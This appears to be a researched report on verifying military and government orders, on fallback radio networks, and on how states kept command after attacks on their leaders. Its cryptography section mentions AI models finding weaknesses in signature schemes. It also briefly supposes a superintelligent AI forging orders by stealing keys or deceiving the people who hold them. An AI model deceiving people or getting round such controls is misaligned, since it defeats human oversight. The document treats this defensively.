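The Air Force is still investing in HF. A contractor is modernising the 13-station network under a $177 million contract running until August 2028, according to Shephard Media's *Collins Aerospace to modernise HF radio comms network for US Air Force*. In August 2026 the Air Force was also exploring digital HF for its next land-based nuclear missile, to avoid jamming and reliance on satellites (ExchangeMonitor's *Air Force explores digital high frequency for Sentinel, planned re-certification decision nears* (2026)).

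Civilian agencies have two main high-frequency (HF) radio networks. FEMA uses its own to stay in touch with places such as Guam when other systems fail, according to its *Guam’s Emergency Communications Capabilities Expand* (2018), and tests it twice a month, according to FEMA data updated in July 2025. The other, SHARES, lets government bodies, infrastructure companies and relief organisations pool radios they already own, as CISA's *SHARES Program Information* explains. Using existing radios keeps costs low, and HigherGov's *SHAred RESources (SHARES) Contingency Communications Program* (2026) reproduces a provisional official forecast of $2 million to $5 million for a new five-year support contract, or at most about $1 million a year.

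CISA, which runs SHARES, may lose staff. The administration's 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 of the agency's posts, leaving 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but it is unclear whether SHARES would lose any. Volunteers could fill some gaps. The Civil Air Patrol, a civilian auxiliary of the Air Force, has nearly 750 HF radios without automatic link establishment and more than 19,000 members trained on its radio systems.

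None of these networks could carry a department's normal traffic. At 10,000 bits per second, a ten-megabyte file takes more than two hours to send, so officials have to decide in advance which messages to send and keep them short. Testing each network separately does not measure the risk of losing several at once. To measure that, an agency would have to switch off mains power, internet, telephones and satellite timing together and see whom its staff could still reach.

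HF radio works in practice. Connecticut's HF radios helped crews in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene, when local infrastructure was unusable. In early 2026, more than 30 operators at 28 locations across Alaska tested HF links, one of them 545 miles long. *Arctic Connect validates HF communication across Alaska* (Rosso, 2026) reports that some stations connected immediately and others had to adjust their equipment. Operators at the military's joint operations centre could hear the other stations clearly but at first had no confirmation that anyone could hear them.

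## How can people tell that an order is genuine?

A channel that survives an attack is useful only if the people using it can trust what they hear. If the line fails, a commander can still follow standing instructions or try a fallback, but if an attacker controls it, the commander may do what the attacker wants.

Suppose that a garrison gains 10 points by obeying a genuine order instead of following its standing instructions, and loses 100 by obeying a forged one. It should then obey only if the order is more than about 91% likely to be genuine. If more than one order in eleven is false, and the garrison cannot tell which, it would be better off without a channel for receiving orders. An attacker can also send the false order at the worst moment.

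Britain's wartime sabotage service, the Special Operations Executive, kept using a compromised radio channel in the occupied Netherlands. In March 1942 the Germans caught one of its radio operators, Huub Lauwers, and made him go on transmitting. He left out the security check that was supposed to show he was free, but the staff in London carried on. They dropped dozens more agents to reception parties controlled by the Germans, who later killed most of the agents. The staff might well have been more careful if Lauwers had gone silent.

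### Codes, challenges and second people

A sealed code is a secret that two people receive in advance, so that one can later quote it to prove to the other who they are or that an order is genuine. The American president carries a card of codes to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon's command centre. Missile crews keep other codes in sealed packets and compare them with the code in a launch order. This method needs no computer and works over a very poor radio link, but it proves only that the sender has the code. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his memoirs that a president's card once went missing for months while aides told inspectors that the president had it. Anyone who overhears a code can repeat it, so each should work only once.

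Challenge and response protects against such repetition. The receiver sends an unpredictable challenge, such as two letters from a secret table, and the caller has to give the matching answer. If the answer is also two letters, a random guess has a 1 in 676 chance of being right, so the receiver should stop accepting answers after a few failures. Both sides have to transmit, so a submarine that is keeping radio silence can't use this method. It can also fail if an attacker between the two parties relays the challenge to the real commander and the correct answer back to the receiver. The attacker can then send false orders, unless the answer depends on the wording of the order as well as on the challenge.

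The two-person rule mainly guards against a single traitor or a single mistake. If each of two officers would accept 10% of forgeries, and their errors were independent, they would both accept the same forgery only 1% of the time. But officers who read the same screen and open the same packet will tend to make the same error, and neither can detect a perfect forgery. The second officer adds more protection by checking the order with headquarters over a separate line.

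### Signatures that depend on hard mathematics

Digital signatures remove the need to share secrets. The sender keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The sender uses the private key to produce a signature for one particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. A president could sign a single order that every base could verify, and no base could use what it knew to forge another order.

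Each receiver needs a true copy of the public key, because an attacker who substitutes a different one can forge orders that pass every check. An attacker might also steal the private key, or break into the president's computer and make it sign something other than what the screen shows. Signatures also rely on computational security, which means that a forger could work out the private key, but only with an impractical amount of calculation. Experts believe this largely because they have repeatedly tried and failed to find a shortcut.

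AI models can now find shortcuts that experts have missed. HAWK, a candidate for a new American signature standard, was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a private key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

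Anyone who recovers a private key can sign any message as its owner. This makes the attack easy to verify, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, because anyone can run the code and check whether it produces valid signatures. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. No deployed system used HAWK, and PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack makes two years of human review look like much weaker evidence that a scheme is secure, though it does not show that other signature schemes are weak.

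In December 2026 the concern spread to cryptography already in use. On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of it. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

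The companies did not name the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the government's advice that they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for signatures and for agreeing on secret keys. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was broken, though Schneier added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people.

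The intended replacements, called post-quantum standards, rely on different mathematics, and NIST (2026), the American standards institute, remains confident in them. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on the mathematics behind two of these standards. However, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, found that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace any scheme that fails.

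Replacing signatures had seemed less urgent than replacing encryption, because an enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, whereas a forged signature works only while people still accept that type of signature. Valsorda now thinks both need replacing immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order earlier this year moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The NSA has also told operators to set priorities for equipment they cannot update, which could include old radios and satellites.

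None of these announcements shows that anyone can forge a military order today. They don't identify any military system that depends on the affected mathematics, and sealed paper codes don't depend on it. A government whose orders rely on vulnerable signatures can't know how long it has to replace them, because another laboratory or a foreign intelligence service could find the same weaknesses.

### One-time tags

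Some forms of authentication would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter proposed one in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). The sender and receiver share a secret key that determines which formula they use from a large family. The sender applies the formula to the message and attaches the result, called a tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the tags match.

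In a small example, the message is a number and the key is two secret numbers, 37 and 58. The sender multiplies the message by 37, adds 58, divides by 101, and uses the remainder as the tag. Message 12 gives 502, so its tag is 98. An eavesdropper who sees that message and tag cannot rule out any value for the first secret number, because each one has a second number that fits. That leaves 101 possible keys, and each gives a different tag for message 13. A forger can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right, and a faster computer would not improve the odds.

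Real tags are much longer. With a fresh secret key and an ideal 64-bit tag, each guess has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right, so the chance that any of a million forgery attempts succeeds is about 5 in 100 trillion. With a 32-bit tag, it would be about 1 in 4,300. *Protecting communications against forgery* (2003) calls the proof of such a bound "a simple matter of counting".

In exchange, the users must deliver the keys in advance, guard them, and use each one only once. If the sender in the example used the same key for message 20, the tag would be 91. The eavesdropper could then solve two equations for the two secret numbers and forge a tag for any message. *Equivocation-resistant multiparty digital signature for quantum networks* (2025) describes a way to reuse the same formula safely by encrypting every tag with fresh random digits, but that still uses up 64 secret bits per message. Receivers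 also have to cross off each used key so that they can reject a genuine order that someone has recorded and sent again.

The keys take up little space. If each order uses two 64-bit numbers, the keys for a hundred orders a day would fill less than 600 kilobytes in a year. Longer messages need longer keys, but *Security aspects of the Authentication used in Quantum Cryptography* notes that the key's length grows only with the logarithm of the message's length.

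Delivering and guarding the keys is much harder. Couriers have to bring them to every post before the attack, and each pair of posts that communicate needs its own set, so fifty posts that all communicate with one another need 1,225 sets. If they shared one set instead, an enemy who captured any post could forge orders to the other 49. Scattered successors need keys as well. If each of ten has a 1% chance of losing a set to an enemy, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

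Even a partial leak of the key can help an attacker forge a message. *Direct Proof of Security of Wegman-Carter Authentication with Partially Known Key* (Abidin and Larsson, 2013) studies an attacker with partial knowledge of the key. If the key falls short of perfect randomness by one part in a trillion, the average risk of forgery stays at roughly one in a trillion per message. But the attacker can occasionally learn from a genuine tag that a forgery now has a much better chance of succeeding, and can wait silently for that moment before trying.

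A tag also can't settle a dispute over who sent an order, because the receiver has the same key and could have made the tag. Signatures would be better evidence if two people claimed to be president and a court had to establish who had ordered what.

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that defences against a superintelligent AI system should rest on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. One-time tags meet this standard unusually well. To forge an order, such a system would have to steal the keys or deceive the people who hold them, and defenders would have at least some chance of noticing.

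### Faces and voices

People who know each other often rely on a familiar voice instead of a code. On 20 July 1944, officers who had tried to kill Hitler announced that he was dead and ordered troops to seal off Berlin's government quarter. Major Otto Remer, who commanded some of those troops, went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who put him on the telephone to Hitler. Hitler asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer did, and he turned his men against the plotters.

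Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, and impersonators have used the names, voices or faces of several senior officials.

| Date | Person imitated | What the impersonators did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Volodymyr Zelensky, president of Ukraine | Hackers put a video on a television channel's website that showed him telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms | Zelensky denied it in a video the same day, and social networks removed the forgery |
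| September 2024 | Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister | Someone with his face and voice held a live video call with the American senator Ben Cardin | Cardin became suspicious of the questions and ended the call |
| February 2025 | Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister | Callers asked business leaders for money to free kidnapped journalists | One businessman sent nearly €1 million, which police later froze |
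| May 2025 | Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Senators, governors and executives received calls and messages in her name | Some of them became suspicious, and the FBI investigated |
| June 2025 | Marco Rubio, American secretary of state | Three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress received messages on the app Signal, some with an imitation of his voice | The State Department said the attempts had failed, and warned its diplomats in July |

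In December 2025 the FBI warned that people were still impersonating senior American officials, and that some activity dated back to 2023. Nobody can tell from the known cases how often impersonation works, because other cases may have gone unnoticed.

The Zelensky video was crude, with a head that did not quite match the body. The Ukrainian government had also warned citizens about two weeks earlier to expect such a forgery, and the president could immediately appear on camera himself. A leader in a shelter with no outside line could not issue a denial. An attacker who wanted people to believe a forged surrender would therefore benefit from cutting off the real leader's communications first.

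The simplest defence is to end a suspicious call and ring back on a number already known to be right, or to ask for a password agreed in person. An encrypted app protects messages from outsiders, but it doesn't ensure that everyone in the conversation should be there. In March 2025, American officials discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group, and nobody noticed that one of them had accidentally added a journalist.

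### Genuine senders, false warnings

Authentication shows who sent a message but not whether its contents are true. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 came over the correct lines from the real computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack.

On 9 November 1979, exercise data put the same false attack on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Fighters took off, and so did the president's command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers contacted the warning sites directly and ruled out an attack.

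On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed a missile attack, but the number of missiles kept changing. The Pentagon's displays did not match, and NORAD's own showed no attack. Bomber crews had started their engines by the time officers decided that the warning was false. NORAD had been constantly sending test messages to check its lines. These looked like attack reports with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and a failing chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The same thing happened three days later while engineers were still looking for the fault. NORAD later changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports.

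A one-time tag would have exposed the 1980 error only if a computer had added the tag before the message passed through the faulty chip. It would not have helped in 1979, because the false data was already in the warning system and every message would have carried a valid tag.

### When people reject genuine orders

Strict authentication also rejects some real orders. A tag normally fails if even one bit of the message changes on the way. An order of 100 characters with a 64-bit tag is 864 bits long. If a poor radio link corrupts one bit in 1,000, about 58% of genuine copies will fail the check. If the sender transmits three copies, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 19%. An error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that the receiver can repair small amounts of damage, usually does much better.

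People can also reject an order that arrives intact, especially if they have recently seen a forgery. The garrison that needed to be 91% sure would ignore every order once it thought one in five was false, even if the attacker never sent another forgery. Doubt also gives an excuse to subordinates who would rather not obey.

A real recording of a leader can create doubt as well. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and was not seen in public for weeks. When his government released a video of him at the new year, he looked so stiff that some opponents called it a forgery. Later analysis found no good evidence of that, but on 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers cited the video as a reason to doubt his fitness and tried to seize power. Loyal forces defeated them within hours. In 2026, there were similar doubts about whether Iran's new leader was issuing orders himself. People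 who have lived through a false alarm, such as Hawaii's missile alert in 2018, may also hesitate when they receive a real alert.

People who doubt an order may believe it only when someone they trust delivers it. In late 1945, Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer hiding on the Philippine island of Lubang, found leaflets carrying his general's order to surrender. He and his three companions examined them and decided they were an enemy trick. Onoda kept fighting for another 28 years, during which his group killed about 30 people. He stopped in March 1974, after his former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, travelled to Lubang and read him the order in person.

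## What have past attacks on leaders and networks shown?

Real attacks seldom test orders of succession, dispersal plans and fallback channels, so planners learn about them mostly from exercises. Four attacks since 2001 did test some of these arrangements. The attackers broke different things in each case, so "recovery" means something different in each.

| Case | Target | What failed | What replaced it | Recovery time |
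|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 2001 | New York and Washington | Calls between leaders, and orders to pilots | Repeated calls, then military bases with better equipment | Six and a half hours to a secure video meeting |
| Ukraine, February 2022 | Kyiv and a satellite internet network | Tens of thousands of modems, and some planned command posts | Land lines, mobile phones, another satellite service and a divided cabinet | Days for the network, over a month for many modems |
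| Hezbollah, September 2024 | Pagers, radios and senior commanders | Trusted communications and most of the top command | A new operations room, then a new leader | About three days for military command, 32 for a new leader |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | The president, air defences and power in Caracas | The president's protection | The vice president | Less than a day for a successor, up to 36 hours for power in some areas |

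### The United States on 11 September 2001

The hijackers did not attack any communications system or kill anyone in the presidential line of succession, but the government still struggled to coordinate its actions.

President George W. Bush was visiting a school in Florida when the 9/11 attacks began. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry, found that his line to the White House shelter kept cutting off, and that for a time he could not reach the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Rumsfeld had gone to the Pentagon car park to help with the rescue, and did not join the military's emergency conference call until almost an hour after an airliner hit the building. Air Force One took off at about 9:54 with no destination. Ari Fleischer, the president's press secretary, recalls in the Miller Center's *‘You're authorized to go to DEFCON 3’* that the television signal on board came and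 went as the aircraft passed over cities.

Officials on the ground had working phone lines but were often not on the same call as the people they needed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the White House and the Pentagon each started its own conference call. According to the 9/11 Commission, none of the three included the right people from both the FAA and the military before 10:00 a.m. The FAA joined the Pentagon's call 48 minutes late, and its representative had no responsibility for hijackings.

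Vice President Dick Cheney, who was in the shelter, authorised fighters between 10:10 and 10:15 to shoot down an airliner believed to be approaching. It had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. His order reached an air defence centre in New York State at 10:31 as a text message, but officers there were unsure how pilots should carry it out and did not pass it on. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

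Meanwhile, a second group of fighters was taking off with permission to fire at the pilots' discretion. Their general had received his instructions from a Secret Service agent who was on one phone with him and another with a colleague at the White House. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about these aircraft, and military headquarters apparently didn't either. The first group of pilots, by contrast, had less authority than the leaders believed.

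Delegated authority worked better. Rumsfeld raised the alert level of the armed forces at 10:43 after concluding that he had the power to do so, and briefed the president half an hour later.

The White House had asked for continuity measures at 9:59. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief at the time of the attacks, recalls in ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) that every federal agency received orders to staff an alternative headquarters outside Washington. Department officials then took turns living at two fortified sites, usually for 90 days at a time. CBS News' *The Shadow Government* counts at least 75 of these officials and describes the arrangement as the first real use of a plan from the Eisenhower years.

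The president's own recovery took most of the day. His first stop was an air base in Louisiana, where the room intended for his statement had no telephones or electrical outlets. He reached a better-equipped base in Nebraska at 2:50 p.m. and met his main advisers by secure video at about 3:15, according to the 9/11 Commission. He addressed the country from the White House at 8:30 that evening. Repairs to Air Force One's communications took far longer. Aviation Week's *Communication fixes to Air Force One since 9/11 have cost $58 million* reports that work was still under way after the Air Force had committed that sum.

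The 9/11 Commission's investigators looked into the continuity plans only as far as they needed to understand what key officials did that day, according to a note to the *Wartime* chapter. It is therefore unclear how quickly the alternative headquarters could have run the government.

### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 began with both a military assault and a cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service with thousands of customers in Ukraine. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the service's American owner, Viasat, intruders got into the system that operators used to manage the network and sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once. The modems accepted the commands because they were valid, even though the intruders had no authority to send them. The commands overwrote part of the modems'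 memory, and tens of thousands of modems went offline across Europe.

The attack damaged neither the satellite nor its ground stations. Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems and was still sending more. The attack also disrupted wind turbines far from the war. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* puts the number that malfunctioned at 5,800, and German operators could no longer monitor theirs remotely.

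The military effect of the Viasat hack is disputed. Viasat maintains that the government users it managed directly were unaffected, but Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022), a Reuters story, cites contracts under which KA-SAT served Ukrainian military and police units. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications". In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he later said that the army used satellites only as a backup and that its land lines kept working. Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, where Russian jamming sometimes forced commanders to deliver orders in person. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the hack worsened front-line communications.

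President Volodymyr Zelensky refused to leave Kyiv because he thought that leaving would destroy public confidence. Foreign governments had offered to evacuate him, and some Ukrainian security officials argued that the state could lose its institutional power without a president. Ukrainska Pravda's *24 February 2022 reconstructed. Episode 2* (2023), which draws on interviews with those involved, describes how the cabinet split in two. The ministers needed for the defence effort stayed in Kyiv, and at least 12 others, enough for a quorum, travelled west by train for about 20 hours. Both halves continued to meet online, as they had learned to do during the Covid pandemic.

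Parliament met that morning for about ten minutes. It approved martial law and let its Speaker, Ruslan Stefanchuk, decide where, when and how it would vote in future. Stefanchuk was next in line for the presidency. He and Zelensky agreed to stay apart, though they met once on the first day. Stefanchuk slept somewhere different each night for about a month.

Some of Ukraine's official plans would have put leaders in greater danger. Ukrainska Pravda's *24 February 2022 reconstructed. Episode 3* (2023) quotes the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, explaining that most ministries' protected command posts were in the north and east of the country. They were there because Soviet planners had expected an attack from the west. His ministry's post was in Hostomel, a town just outside Kyiv that was among the first places Russian forces attacked. Reznikov ignored the plan and moved between friends'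 homes.

Improvisation also caused problems. Volunteers set up checkpoints all over Kyiv, and at one of them they forced the energy minister to the ground and refused to believe who he was. Nobody from Kherson appeared on a video call with the regions, because most of its security officials had already fled.

Zelensky's decision to stay in Kyiv looks right in hindsight. Oleksandr Kubrakov, then the infrastructure minister, thinks that having the top leaders in one bunker made decisions much faster. Zelensky could also show himself in the city, which later helped him refute the forged surrender video. But he was gambling that Kyiv would hold out. The half of the cabinet in western Ukraine and the Speaker were the backup, and they never had to show whether they could govern alone. Axios' *Blinken* (2022) reports that the American secretary of state said Ukraine had a continuity plan in case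 Zelensky died.

Ukraine protected its records by moving copies abroad. Shortly before the invasion, parliament changed a law that had required most government data to stay on servers inside the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) recounts how Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and Ukrainian officials loaded them with land, tax and population registers. By December 2022 the project covered 27 ministries and 10 million gigabytes of data. Other providers, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, also hosted state services, according to dev.ua. Copies in several countries are safe from the capture of any one building, but officials can use them only while they have a connection and the provider keeps cooperating.

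Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has made the same point about dependence more sharply. The first terminals arrived four days after the invasion, and the armed forces came to rely on thousands of them because they resisted jamming. Their links have nevertheless failed several times:

- **Autumn 2022:** Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage in part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive, according to three people cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.
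- **July 2025:** A software failure at SpaceX cut the service along the entire front for two and a half hours, as Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reported.
- **October 2026:** During a dispute between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, terminals on drones began losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour, and a day later above 60 to 80. Several operations failed before the limit rose again. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) notes that sources in the Western press blame the American administration.

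Russia caused none of these interruptions. Starlink, which had replaced a hacked network, proved hard for Russia to disrupt, but its owner, a faulty program and probably an allied government could each restrict it. Ukraine is now looking for ways around Starlink, and its NATO allies want their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*).

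### Hezbollah in 2024

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party backed by Iran, had tried to protect itself from surveillance by using simpler technology. In February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told members to get rid of their mobile phones because Israel could use them to spy on the group. Hezbollah gave thousands of its people pagers, which only receive messages and so do not reveal where their owners are.

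Hezbollah had chosen pagers as its fallback channel because they were harder to track, but it had not managed to check who was really making them. Israel had secretly arranged to supply them with explosives inside. The pagers blew up across Lebanon and Syria on 17 September 2024, and hand-held radios blew up the next day. The explosions killed about 40 people, including two children, and wounded more than 3,000. A Hezbollah official told Reuters that injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action.

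Attacks on the leadership followed within days. On 20 September an Israeli air strike killed Ibrahim Aqil and other commanders of Hezbollah's elite force while they were meeting in Beirut. Commanders who no longer trusted any device had more reason to meet face to face, which may have made them easier to kill together. On 27 September Israel bombed Hezbollah's underground headquarters and killed Nasrallah. His expected successor, Hashem Safieddine, died in another strike about a week later. Hezbollah did not announce a new leader until 29 October, when it named Naim Qassem, Nasrallah's deputy.

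Military command returned sooner. Sources close to Hezbollah told Reuters that commanders were in disarray until they set up a new operations room 72 hours after Nasrallah's death. Fighters in southern Lebanon already had orders, weapons and tunnels, so they could keep fighting in the meantime. On 24 November, Hezbollah fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles into Israel, one of its heaviest barrages of the war.

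Hezbollah could still fire rockets, but it was defeated. Three days after that barrage, it accepted a ceasefire without the truce in Gaza that Nasrallah had insisted on. It is hard to know how much the loss of its leaders contributed to the defeat, since Israel was also bombing its weapons stores and fighting it on the ground.

### Venezuela in January 2026

American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. More than 150 aircraft took part. Helicopters landed troops at Maduro's compound at about two in the morning and were back over the sea within two and a half hours. Cuba announced that 32 of its citizens had died, including members of its armed forces and security services.

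Parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump credited American expertise with turning off the lights. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military's cyber and space commands had helped clear a path for the helicopters, but he did not describe what they had done. The New York Times later reported, citing American officials, that a cyberattack had cut the power and that other cyber operations had interfered with air defence radar. Most residents had electricity again within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the compound had none for up to 36 hours. Bombs also fell in that area, and the public accounts don't separate the damage they did from the effects of the cyberattack. Public evidence of a deliberate attack on telephones or the internet is even weaker, since both also fail when they lose power.

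The presidency passed quickly to the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez. Venezuela's supreme court ordered her that same day to take over, the armed forces recognised her on 4 January, and she took the oath on 5 January. The constitution distinguishes between temporary and permanent absences, and requires an election within 30 days if a permanent absence occurs early in a term. The court treated the abduction as a forced absence that did not fit neatly into either category, so Rodríguez could govern without calling an election.

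Ministries, courts and army units all continued to function, which would count as a success on most continuity checklists. But the United States had left these institutions in place, removed the leader and put pressure on his successor, who was soon cooperating on oil exports. A government with a sound order of succession can replace its leader overnight and still give the attacker much of what it wanted.

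### Killing leaders by the numbers

The best evidence on heads of state comes from *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken. They collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from countries where nobody does, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones. Whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking.

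Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on their countries' institutions. The effects on war were weaker and mixed, with some signs that assassinations made small conflicts worse and ended large ones sooner.

Researchers disagree more about armed groups. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that removing leaders did not generally make groups more likely to collapse. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) and Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found that removing leaders helped to defeat groups.

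| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 cases in which groups lost leaders, 1945–2004 | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | Religious groups collapsed 17% of the time after losing leaders, and 33% of the time otherwise |
| Johnston | 118 attempts to remove leaders in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | Successful and failed attempts | Governments were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to win after a success |
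| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | How long groups lasted with and without losing a leader | Groups that lost a leader in their first year were over eight times as likely to end, but the effect vanished after about 20 years |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Jordan included senior figures below the top leader and looked for a collapse soon after the group lost one, while Price considered only top leaders and counted groups that ended years later. Johnston asked whether the government won its campaign, which can happen while the group still exists.

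The choice of comparison matters more. Suppose there are 100 strong groups, each with a 20% chance of collapsing, and 100 weak ones, each with a 60% chance, and that killing a group's leader raises its chance by ten percentage points. If governments concentrate on the most dangerous groups and kill the leaders of 80 strong ones and 20 weak ones, 38% of the groups that lost leaders will collapse, compared with 52% of the rest. The killings would appear to help groups survive, even though they made both kinds more likely to collapse. This could explain some of Jordan's result. Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts largely avoids the problem, but it works only if luck decides which attempts succeed. A disorganised group may be both easier to hit and closer to defeat.

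Jordan (2014) argued in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that groups survive the loss of a leader when they have a bureaucracy and popular support. This agrees with Price's finding that older groups cope better. Since most states are older and more bureaucratic than any armed group, these findings suggest that a state is unlikely to fall apart just because its leader dies.

### Weak targets, few combined attacks

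Attackers also choose victims they expect to beat. Suppose killing leaders had no effect in the example above, but attackers picked 80 weak groups and 20 strong ones. Then 52% of their targets would collapse, compared with 28% of the groups they left alone. A planner in a well-defended country who read those figures would greatly overestimate the danger. The same bias affects single cases. Israel had spent years penetrating Hezbollah before it struck, and the United States had overwhelming military superiority over Venezuela.

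The statistical studies recorded whether a country became more democratic, a war ended or a group dissolved, usually over months or years. None measured command capacity. A government that could not give orders for three days, as reportedly happened to Hezbollah's commanders, would appear in such data to have survived, even though three days could be decisive in a fast war.

The samples also provide little evidence about what happens when an attacker kills leaders and cuts their communications at the same time. Of the four cases, only the attack on Hezbollah combined the two, and Hezbollah is not a state. Iran's wars of 2025 and 2026 add another example. In Venezuela the attackers took the president alive, may not have deliberately attacked telephones or the internet, and left after a few hours, which let his successor take office. In Ukraine the president survived. On 11 September the leaders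 survived and nobody attacked their networks.

Large democracies have lost leaders to assassins, but nearly always one at a time and with telephone and telegraph lines still working. Lyndon Johnson took the oath about two hours after a gunman shot John F. Kennedy in 1963. James Garfield lived for 79 days after he was shot in 1881 and could do almost no work, yet his vice president did not take over until he died. The nearest thing to a decapitation attack on the American government came on 14 April 1865, when John Wilkes Booth fatally shot Abraham Lincoln and an accomplice stabbed the secretary of state, who survived. A third man was supposed to kill the vice president, Andrew Johnson, but lost his nerve.

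## What happened to Iran's command when its leaders were hunted?

Iran has probably been through the most sustained decapitation attack on any state in recent decades. Israel killed many of its top commanders in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 it killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and then spent weeks hunting his subordinates using networks it had broken into. The Iranian state survived and its forces kept fighting. But Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, has governed from hiding since, and in December 2026 his foreign minister had still not met him.

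### Two rounds of killings

Iran's supreme leader holds office for life, commands the armed forces and outranks the elected president. His power depends heavily on the Revolutionary Guards, who are separate from the regular army, control most of the country's missiles and help suppress unrest.

The first killings came on 13 June 2025, at the start of a 12-day war. Israeli strikes killed Hossein Salami, who commanded the Guards; Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces; and Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who ran the Guards' missile force. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* reports that Israel could redirect missiles in flight and that it adjusted the strike on Hajizadeh as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Israeli officials had also discussed killing Khamenei and his closest advisers, but had agreed with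 the United States that Iran's nuclear programme came first.

Eight months later, the two countries targeted the leadership at once. Israel had tracked Khamenei's almost weekly meetings with those advisers for much of the previous year. When it learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning, the attackers changed their timing to match. Khamenei died above ground in his residence, among members of his family. The strikes also killed the defence minister, the head of the defence council and the men who had replaced Salami and Bagheri.

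| Post | Killed in June 2025 | Killed on 28 February 2026 | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
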